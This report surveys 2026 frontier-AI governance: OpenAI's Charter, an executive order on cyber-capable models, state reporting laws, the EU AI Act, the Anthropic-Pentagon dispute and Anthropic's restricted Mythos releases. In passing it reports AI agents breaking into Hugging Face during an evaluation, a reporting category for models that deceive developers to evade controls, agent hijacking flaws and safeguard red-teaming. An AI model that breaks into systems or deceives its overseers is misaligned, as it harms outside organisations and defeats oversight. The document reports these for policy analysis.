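OpenAI's 2018 Charter commits the company to stop competing with another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project", and start assisting it, if that project comes close to building AGI first. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be that the other project has "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

The clause could apply to a state project, since the Charter does not say that the other project must be a company. If the US government started its own programme and OpenAI thought the programme careful and well-intentioned, the Charter would call on OpenAI to help. OpenAI could help by lending researchers or sharing safety methods, and might not have to transfer its weights. The Charter also commits OpenAI to avoid uses of AGI that unduly concentrate power, which would give it a reason to refuse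 a government it distrusted.

However, the clause applies only when another project is ahead of OpenAI. If OpenAI itself were closest to a decisive capability, nothing in the Charter would commit it to inviting the government into its project.

The clause also probably no longer binds OpenAI in practice. The agreement governing OpenAI's former for-profit company put the Charter's principles ahead of profit. In October 2025, OpenAI turned that company into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance a stated public benefit against shareholders' interests. A rival or an agency would struggle to enforce the Charter in court, because it is a statement of principles and lets OpenAI judge whether each condition is met. OpenAI and Anthropic both expect AI systems to do much of their research within a few years, and they still compete. OpenAI could say that Anthropic has not met the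 Charter's conditions, and nobody outside the company has the authority to overrule it.

### Executive Order 14409

The main federal arrangement is the order Trump signed on 2 June 2026, after the dispute over its May draft. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to set up two things with other parts of government.

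The first was a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations. The agencies would set a threshold, and the director of the NSA would decide which models reach it. The order calls a model above the threshold a "covered frontier model".

The second was a voluntary framework for developers, who would be able to:

- ask the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model;
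- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners;
- help the government choose those partners, which would get early access in order to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

A law-firm note published by Mondaq calls the cut from 90 days to 30 the most significant change from earlier drafts, and points out that the order gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners. Thirty days is a maximum, so a lab could offer a shorter period and still comply. The period is counted back from a planned release to partners, so if a lab has no plan to release the model to anyone, nothing determines when government access should begin.

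The order covers only cyber capabilities. A model that could do AI research might well qualify, because it would probably also be good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, but the government would have to know about the model before the NSA could test it.

Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorizes a compulsory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. Agencies therefore cannot use the section as authority for a licence, but Congress could still create one by law, and the order leaves the agencies' existing powers intact. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review go a little too far in calling the clause an explicit prohibition on mandatory licensing.

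Those existing powers make participation less voluntary than the text suggests. According to the note on Mondaq, labs may feel obliged to take part, since refusing could damage their reputation and attract national security scrutiny. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions that the administration had already required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. It also warns that the government could miss important models if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are narrow or if the review is too short. A lab that takes part may face more probing questions about its training data and model design.

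A presidential memorandum of 5 June, known as NSPM-11, directs defence and intelligence officials to work with industry on the security of data centres and advanced AI, which could include sharing information, joint testing and technical support. A lab that accepted this help would reach the third level of involvement, government protection. The memorandum supports the order's aims but does not require a lab to report a new capability before receiving help.

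### The framework that the White House did not publish

A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the voluntary framework was ready but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Officials discussed it with technology companies the next day. The Standard's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta among those that reportedly attended.

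The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). The administration did not plan to publish it, so the public and much of the industry could not find out which models it covered, what its thresholds were or who the trusted partners were. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the arrangement was still unpublished.

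*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that the plan would exempt models whose weights anyone can download. The review would therefore fall mainly on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which keep control of their models. The exemption probably helps American open models compete with Chinese ones. But it matters less for a decisive capability, since a lab that wanted a lasting advantage would be unlikely to publish the weights.

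Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, criticised the plan for a different reason. According to The Standard, he said the United States still had no predictable process, set out in law, for evaluating the security of frontier models. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether a lab has kept to an unpublished agreement. The framework could contain a clause on internal models, but a voluntary framework would not legally oblige a lab to comply.

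### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The document is one page long. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) sets out its four commitments:

1. The company monitors its models during training and deployment for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats, and prevents them from hacking or gaining unintended access to systems.
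2. An internal team checks that these controls work and fixes problems.
3. An independent external auditor assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives reports from the internal team and the auditors.

The first commitment applies during training, so the Accord can cover a model that nobody outside the company has used. But the reports go to the board. None of the four commitments requires the company or its auditor to inform a government, so the auditor may know about a dangerous capability months before any official does.

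The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards. Crowell & Moring warns that this could cause antitrust problems, since private plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development. The Accord says it may make sense "over time" to turn the commitments into law, but does not support doing so immediately.

### Duties under state law

State laws are stricter because they are mandatory. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework, and publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model.

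They must also report critical safety incidents to the California Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The law recognises only a few kinds of incident:

- theft of or tampering with model weights that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk;
- loss of control over a model that leads to death or injury;
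- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

A serious event can fall outside this list. During an evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California officials said the incident did not meet the state's reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. GovAI recommends that reporting laws also cover near misses, as well as incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.

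SB 53 has one rule for internal models that applies even without an incident. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets and reports to the Office of Emergency Services, a large developer must send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its frontier models. The developer also must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models.

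*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the reasoning behind the law. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence. It also gives public bodies the power to verify what companies claim. The approach is meant to produce evidence for later laws without locking in bad rules too early. The paper acknowledges that California still has to respond to the prospect of fully automated AI research. Some people who worked on it have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI and the California office that receives the reports.

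New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that it also applies to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, which must register with the state by that date. They must publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A new state office, DIGIT, will oversee the labs. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which is little for companies that earn billions.

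Illinois' SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, has similar requirements and adds independent audits of whether companies comply with their safety rules. An auditor could notice that a lab's account of its internal models was incomplete. But a lab that had automated its research could still pass the audit if it followed every safety rule.

### The European code

The European Union AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. A code of practice published in July 2025 sets out how companies can comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

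Companies that follow the safety chapter give the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most capable models, normally before putting it on the European market. They also report serious incidents. The first report on an incident is due within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

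The EU's rules covered the break-in at Hugging Face better than California's did. GovAI notes that OpenAI reported it to EU authorities. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) agrees that the incident was reportable but warns that future ones may not be.

The AI Act also requires an earlier notice, which depends on training rather than on an incident. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing the threshold of 10^25 operations of training computation, or of learning that it will. However, the notice mainly concerns the model's size, and many models already on sale are above the threshold. Officials would not learn from it that a particular model had begun to do AI research.

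It is less clear whether the Act applies to a model that a lab never sells. The general-purpose rules are for companies that place a model on the European market, and the Act's preamble suggests an exception for some purely internal uses. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 American and European legal texts, passed and proposed, and found that "deploy" could usually mean more than public or commercial release. Some of the texts mentioned internal use explicitly. Regulators could cite this finding to argue that internal use counts as deployment, but a lab that wanted to keep quiet could adopt the narrower reading and wait for a challenge.

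### A lab that automates its research in secret

Suppose that in December 2026 a large Californian lab trains a model that can do nearly all of the lab's AI research. The lab does not release the model, and its lead over other labs grows every month. Nobody steals the weights, no agent escapes and no one is hurt.

| Rule | What the lab must do | Whom it must tell | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company frameworks | Apply its own safeguards. Google DeepMind's policy aims at a notice if the public risk is unmitigated | Usually its own leaders | No fixed date |
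| OpenAI's Charter | Nothing, since the lab is ahead | Nobody | Never |
| Executive Order 14409 and the August framework | Nothing by law. It may ask whether the model is covered | The NSA and other agencies, if it chooses | Whenever it chooses |
| White House Accord | Monitor the model and have its controls audited, if it signed | Its auditor and board committee | No fixed date |
| California's SB 53 | Summarise any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | California Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on its own reasonable schedule |
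| New York's RAISE Act | Register and publish a framework. No incident report is due | DIGIT and the public | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Similar duties, plus a compliance audit | The state, the public and an auditor | From the start of 2027 |
| EU AI Act and code | Possibly give notice of the model's size | European Commission | Within two weeks, if the Act applies |

In the United States, the clearest duty that would bring this model to an official's attention is therefore the summary required by SB 53, but that summary may reveal very little. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model helps someone make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious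 crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. It does not cover a lasting lead over all rivals, so the lab could truthfully write that it had assessed these risks and found them low, without mentioning that the model now did most of its research.

The summary would also go to a state emergency agency, which normally prepares for earthquakes and wildfires and is not responsible for the balance of power between countries. SB 53 lets California pass incident reports to the federal government, but in this case there is no incident. An official in Sacramento might still question the lab or call Washington if they understood what a short, cautiously worded summary implied.

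The lab would have a stronger duty if the model deceived its developers to get around their monitoring and this materially increased catastrophic risk. It would then have 15 days to report the deception to California. Federal agencies would also want a report. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that three of them published voluntary practices in October 2026. These cover an agent breaking its operator's controls, even if nobody outside the company is affected, as well as near misses. A lab whose model behaved perfectly would have nothing to report under these practices, even though a well-behaved model could give it a larger advantage than an unreliable one.

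An employee might tell the government instead. SB 53 protects staff who work on critical safety risks if they go to the state attorney general or a federal authority with evidence of a specific and substantial danger to the public. A researcher whose only concern was that the lab was becoming too powerful would have a weaker claim to protection.

An earlier federal rule fitted this case much better. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, used the Defense Production Act to make developers of the largest models tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, how they protected the weights and what their safety tests had found. This duty applied whether or not they released the model. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and no similar federal reporting duty has replaced it.

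## What national security contracts give the government

Even without a federal reporting requirement, officials learn about some AI models because their agencies buy and test them. By the end of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all had agreements with both the Pentagon and the Department of Energy. In early 2026, after a dispute with Anthropic over the terms of their agreement, the Pentagon tried to force the company to accept the terms it wanted.

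### The main agreements

In June 2025, the Pentagon awarded OpenAI an agreement worth up to $200 million to build prototypes for military and administrative work. The project was due to end in July 2026, according to the newsletter Superintelligence. In July 2025, the Pentagon also awarded Anthropic, Google and xAI up to $200 million each. Each company may have received much less, and even the full amount is small compared with what a frontier lab spends on computing power.

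Anthropic was ahead of other AI labs in classified work. Defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A Pentagon security agency vetted the company for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance. Since March 2025, national security users have had their own versions of the model, called Claude Gov, which they reach through partner companies such as Palantir. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had been the only large commercial AI maker with this kind of approval until its talks with the Pentagon broke down.

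The other labs supplied less sensitive systems first. In December 2025, the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, an unclassified platform for its staff, with Google's Gemini. It added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok in 2026. All four labs also sold their models to civilian agencies for a dollar or less.

The Department of Energy matters because its laboratories design nuclear weapons and run some of the world's largest supercomputers. In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for researchers at three nuclear weapons laboratories. Since 2024, Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons, to test whether Claude reveals dangerous nuclear knowledge. In December 2025, all four AI labs were among 24 organizations that signed agreements to support the department's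 Genesis Mission, a programme for using AI in science.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, tests models for national security risks. In August 2024, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that let it examine major new models before and after release. Late that year, CAISI and its British counterpart tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. In 2025, CAISI found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that an attacker could combine to take control of it, and OpenAI fixed them.

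### What a contract buys

A typical contract lets an agency use a finished model on stated terms. The court record describes how this works with Claude Gov. Anthropic trains a model and hands it to the Pentagon or a main contractor. The Pentagon and the cloud companies that host the model test it, and the Pentagon decides whether to approve it for operations. After that, Anthropic cannot alter the model, shut it down or read what soldiers type into it. To make changes, Anthropic has to train a new model, and the testing starts again.

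The Pentagon therefore learns a lot about how this model behaves, but very little about what Anthropic is training next. Like any large customer, it can influence training by reporting problems and asking for changes. It can also reject a model, but that only keeps the model off the Pentagon's own systems. Anthropic can still use it internally or sell it to others.

OpenAI's agreement for classified work, reached in late February 2026, leaves the company with more control over the system. According to OpenAI, the models run only in the cloud, behind safety systems that the company operates and can update. OpenAI said it would not supply models without safety training. It also keeps engineers and safety researchers with security clearances involved, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Inside OpenAI's Pentagon Deal and the Three Red Lines on Military AI* reports.

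In March 2026, Katrina Mulligan, who leads national security work in OpenAI's government business, said these contracts would not compel the company to give the Pentagon access to an AGI, because "We control which models we deploy". A year earlier, The Washington Times (2025) had quoted her as saying that developing AI safely and responsibly "means we have to partner with government". The two statements are compatible, since a lab can be a willing partner and still choose what it shares. But her 2026 answer is a reason to doubt that the Pentagon's suppliers have already agreed to share their most powerful systems.

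Her answer is about contract law, and a government that wanted an AGI would have other powers. Her answer also leaves OpenAI free to offer the government an AGI.

| Arrangement | What the government gets | Access to unreleased models | Say over training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Gov | A finished model built for national security users | None promised in the known terms | It can ask for changes or reject the model for its own use |
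| OpenAI's classified agreement | Models that OpenAI runs in the cloud | OpenAI decides | None in the published terms |
| Work with national laboratories | Models for research, and help with testing nuclear risks | Depends on the project | None known |
| CAISI agreements | Early access for safety testing | Yes, for major models before release | None, though a lab may act on the findings |

CAISI's agreements are the clearest case in which officials can examine a model the public has not seen. However, the 2024 announcement described access in relation to a model's release and did not commit the labs to show CAISI models they intended to keep internal. The full terms of many agreements are secret, so some may go further.

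### The quarrel over two limits

The quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon began over the terms of use. By January 2026, the policy on military work with Claude already allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence gathering. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon kills without a human decision. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing either prohibition.

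In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Amodei argued in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave. He also thought AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. He offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

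The Pentagon mainly argued that elected leaders and their officials should decide how the military fights, and that a supplier should not have a veto. Michael said that at a meeting in December, Anthropic's leaders had suggested the Pentagon call them in real time if it needed an exception. A commander in the middle of an operation could hardly rely on such a call. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, though Amodei assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection to it.

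In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include the "any lawful use" language. On 24 February, he met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had many other vendors that would never hold a veto over it. He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government and its contractors, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions.

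### The Defense Production Act as a threat

The Defense Production Act dates from the Korean War, when the government needed factories to put military orders first. It lets a president make companies accept contracts that national defence requires, and gives the president some control over how materials, services and facilities are distributed. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points out that a government could use its control over distribution to claim so much computing power that nobody outside its own project could train a frontier model. The labs would remain private, but the result could resemble nationalization. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that a literal reading of the act seems to allow this, but that its feasibility is contested, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

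Hegseth's threat was narrower, because he wanted a model the Pentagon already had, without two contract clauses. An official who wanted an unreleased model would first have to know it existed, and would then need the lab's engineers to run and explain it. The government would find it much harder to make researchers cooperate well than to make a company deliver a product by legal order.

The government never carried out this threat. Doing so would have implied that Anthropic was essential to national security, while the other threat implied that the company was a danger to it. The district court later cited this contradiction as evidence that officials did not really fear sabotage.

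### The government's measures

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He wrote that military decisions belonged to the Pentagon, but that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree to its demand. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during the phase-out.

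Hegseth then issued a broader order, also on social media, barring the military's contractors, suppliers and partners from any commercial business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. On 4 March, Anthropic received formal notice that it was a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for companies connected to foreign adversaries.

The Treasury, the State Department, NASA and others cancelled or blocked Claude within days. Even the NNSA, which had helped Anthropic check for nuclear dangers, paused work that used the company's models and sent it stop-work orders.

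The pressure also affected private customers. More than 100 businesses told Anthropic they feared being associated with it. The company estimated that the full measures could cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

The two sides were still negotiating. Michael wrote a memo calling Anthropic a hostile party on 2 March. On the morning of 4 March, he emailed Amodei about the latest draft: "I think we are very close here." The court concluded that officials would probably have made a deal quietly after punishing the company in public.

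### OpenAI's competing deal

OpenAI was negotiating with the Pentagon while Anthropic's talks were failing. It announced its agreement within hours of their collapse, according to Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?*. The deal extended OpenAI's earlier $200 million contract to classified work. OpenAI said it had secured its own red lines against domestic mass surveillance, autonomous weapons without human control, and other high-stakes decisions without human approval.

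Critics, including The Intercept (2026), questioned how OpenAI could have obtained limits that the Pentagon had just refused to give Anthropic. Amodei told his staff that the safety arrangements were mostly "safety theater".

The wording helps explain the difference. OpenAI lets the Pentagon use its models "for all lawful purposes", a term Anthropic had rejected. The limit on autonomous weapons applies where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already requires human control. The contract cites a Pentagon directive of January 2023, and OpenAI might argue that this version still applies if the Pentagon later relaxes its policy. But Anthropic wanted a prohibition that applied whatever the law or Pentagon policy allowed.

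After criticism from inside and outside the company, OpenAI changed the agreement to state that domestic surveillance was not allowed, as Newser's *Altman to OpenAI Staff* reports. Altman admitted that the deal was rushed, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI cannot control Pentagon AI use, says Altman* (2026). He told employees that they might approve of one military strike and disapprove of another but did not "get to weigh in on that"; operational decisions belonged to Hegseth.

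OpenAI's safety systems may give it more practical control than Anthropic had, because they let it watch for misuse, which Anthropic could not do. OpenAI's deal is a compromise in which the government decides how to use a model and the company decides which model to supply. That compromise might not last if the government wanted a model that OpenAI had decided not to supply.

### Two courts, two answers

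Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had used two different laws. The California case concerned a 2010 procurement law (Section 3252), which covers the risk of an "adversary" sabotaging or subverting a national security system. Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled mostly for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and denied it a fair process. Officials had dropped their claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude through a back door after delivering it.

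The ruling did not require the Pentagon to buy Claude. Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its suppliers, but not to impose a government-wide ban and a boycott because a company had criticised it. She also read one filing as a concession by the government that accepting the terms on 27 February would not have spared Anthropic the measures. In that filing, the government argued that the company might secretly build its own moral judgments into a model, whatever the contract said.

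The second case, in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April, the court refused to suspend the designation. The United States was at war with Iran, and the judges gave more weight to the military's control over its AI than to what they called the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

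On 25 September, the court upheld the designation two to one. The 2018 law covers a person who may "manipulate" a product, and the majority held that this did not require bad intentions. Anthropic trains Claude and builds restrictions into it, so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a future version would refuse tasks the Pentagon considered necessary. The judges wrote that what mattered was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach by the government" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

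This reasoning could apply to any frontier lab, because every such lab trains its models to refuse some requests. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the decision invites more aggressive action against contractors the government dislikes. The firm asks whether a logistics company that refused to send staff into a war zone without enough protection would also count as a supply chain risk.

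Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). As of 20 November, the court had not decided. Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), expects the court to grant the rehearing because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

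For now, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own systems and from the work contractors do for it, but other agencies may use Anthropic's products. Michael told Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that the Pentagon had moved about 90 per cent of its classified work to other models by September. ChatGPT and Grok had replaced Claude in Maven, a system that helps commanders interpret battlefield data. On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael said on CNBC that the company was still "definitely" a supply chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The market had valued the company at almost $2 trillion, so the government's measures had not crippled it.

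### Whether closer ties make an early approach more likely

A lab that wants to tell the government about a dangerous capability needs people cleared to discuss secrets, a secure place to do so, and officials who understand what they are told. National security contracts help provide all three. Anthropic's vetting took 18 months. If other labs' vetting takes as long, a lab that starts only after discovering a decisive capability might finish too late. OpenAI already has engineers with security clearances working with the Pentagon. Mulligan probably knows whom to contact, because she previously worked for the Army, the Justice Department, Obama's National Security Council and the office that oversees the intelligence agencies.

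Contracts may also make officials more useful to a lab. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND report that found a company may need government help to protect its model weights from determined foreign states. An agency that already hosts a lab's models on classified computers has some experience guarding them.

The best evidence that such ties can survive a serious quarrel comes from Anthropic. It briefed senior officials at several agencies on Claude Mythos Preview before letting anyone outside the company use the model. It announced the model's first release to partners on 7 April, while suing the government. Ten days later, Amodei had what the company called productive talks at the White House, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using Mythos around the same time. Anthropic also had a practical reason to cooperate, since doing so made the claim that it was a hostile supplier look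 weaker.

However, a lab can reach the government without a military contract. An agreement with CAISI puts the lab in contact with technical experts and leaves military use of its models to be negotiated separately. A lab that wanted to warn the government early without becoming a defence supplier might prefer to go to CAISI first, though it could not stop CAISI from telling the Pentagon.

The quarrel also gives labs a reason to be wary. Hegseth demanded "full, unrestricted access" to Anthropic's models for every lawful purpose, even though the Pentagon could replace Claude within months with similar models from OpenAI, Google or xAI. If one lab had a decisive capability, the government would have no other supplier, so the lab's refusal would matter far more and the government would have a much stronger reason to compel it. Futurism reported that the journalist Kevin Roose called the quarrel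 an "early dress rehearsal" for nationalization.

Michael, by contrast, said the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model and now wanted several. Using several makes sense for ordinary procurement and protects the labs a little, because an agency with alternatives has less need to coerce any one lab. A lab with a decisive lead would lose that protection, because the agency would have no comparable alternative.

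Declining military contracts would not protect a lab from government pressure. The government can use the Defense Production Act on a lab that has never had a contract with it, and the boycott hurt Anthropic partly through private companies that also worked for the government. A lab that feared compulsion would therefore gain more from keeping its capability secret than from staying out of the Pentagon's supply chain.

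That temptation depends on what the lab thinks the government would do. A lab that already accepts all lawful uses would lose less by telling officials about a new model, because it already lets them decide how to use its models within the law. Anthropic has more to lose because it objects to some lawful uses, and the Pentagon has shown how it responds to such objections.

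## What labs did in 2026 when their models became dangerous

During 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each built models that they considered too dangerous to release without limits, and AI agents from both companies broke into other organizations' computers. Each time, the company had to decide whom to tell and how soon. None of these models had decisive capability, but the choices affected the companies' revenue, reputation and relations with Washington. That makes 2026 the closest thing so far to a test of whether a lab would bring in the government voluntarily.

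### Who learned about Claude Mythos Preview, and when

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. The company had trained the model for general use but found that it could discover and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

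Anthropic decided not to release the model to the public. It gave access to 11 named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. They were supposed to use it to repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic chose these organizations itself, and Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026) calls them a hand-picked group.

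An Anthropic official said the company had briefed senior people across the government about its Mythos model "prior to any external release", according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic’s Glasswing initiative raises questions for US cyber operations* (2026). The briefings covered what the model could do in attack and defence, and the agencies involved included CISA and CAISI. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark confirmed in April that the Trump administration knew about the model. "Our position is the government has to know about this stuff," he said, as quoted in Cyber Daily's *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model* (2026).

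The order of events is less certain. By 7 April, many of the partners had already been using the model for several weeks. If Anthropic briefed officials before any outsider had access, it probably did so in March or earlier, around the time it sued the government over the supply chain designation. However, Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports only that the briefings came before the launch of Project Glasswing, the programme for the partners, so some companies could have had the model before officials heard about it. Both accounts come from Anthropic, and outsiders cannot work out from them how long the company waited to tell officials after discovering what the model could do.

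Anthropic also let the government use the model, which is the second level of involvement. By mid-April, US intelligence agencies and CISA were testing it, according to The Decoder's *The White House weighs whether Anthropic's Mythos is too valuable*.

Anthropic had practical reasons to brief the government. A source close to its talks with the White House said turning the technology down would be grossly negligent and a "gift to China". The Straits Times' *White House and Anthropic CEO discuss working together amid rising fear* reports that Amodei's White House meeting in April was the first time the two sides had discussed working together since the quarrel with the Pentagon. Anthropic therefore gave up little by giving the briefings, and they helped it regain some influence. Keeping the model off the open market was more expensive, because the company gave up sales and promised its partners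 up to $100 million in free use.

### Officials were slow to use what they knew

Anthropic briefed the chief information officers of federal agencies on 7 and 8 May, a month after the announcement, and members of the House Homeland Security Committee in mid-May (Washington Technology, *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month*, 2026). But many agencies still did not know whether or how they could use the model, and their technology leaders had no clear direction from the White House (Kelley and DiMolfetta, *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption*, 2026).

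CISA, the agency that helps defend civilian networks, had an obvious need for the model. It received full access only around 10 June, two months after the private partners, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*. Even then, it lacked clear guidance. The quarrel with Anthropic had made the subject awkward for Trump's officials.

A two-month delay was tolerable for a tool that finds software flaws, because private companies were already repairing the most important systems. The same delay could be much more serious if a lab's AI systems were rapidly improving their successors, because the lab might already have a better model by the time officials understood the one they had heard about.

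### An informal veto over Anthropic's customers

In late April, Anthropic wanted to give about 70 more companies access to its Mythos model, for a total of 120. The White House opposed the plan, according to a Wall Street Journal report described in The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). The White House was worried about security, and The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* reports that David Sacks and other officials also believed Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors.

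Anthropic denied that it was short of computing power. It said it was having "collaborative conversations" with the government about adding more organizations (Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026)). On 2 June, it announced about 150 new organizations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* says this followed several weeks of close collaboration with the US government and others.

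No known law required Anthropic to wait for the White House, but the company seems to have waited about a month before adding twice as many organizations as it had first proposed. During that month, the government had something close to a veto (the fourth level of involvement) over who could use one model. Anthropic's consent was only partly voluntary, because it was still trying to persuade the same administration to drop the supply chain designation.

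### Why Anthropic withdrew Fable 5

In early June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the first Mythos-class model that anyone could use. Its safeguards passed questions about hacking and biology to an older, weaker model. Anthropic reserved Mythos 5, which lacked some of these safeguards, for a smaller group of institutions.

In the weeks before Fable 5's launch, US government testers, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organizations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to get past the model's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None found a method that worked across a wide range of hacking tasks. Anthropic warned at the launch that someone would probably find one eventually.

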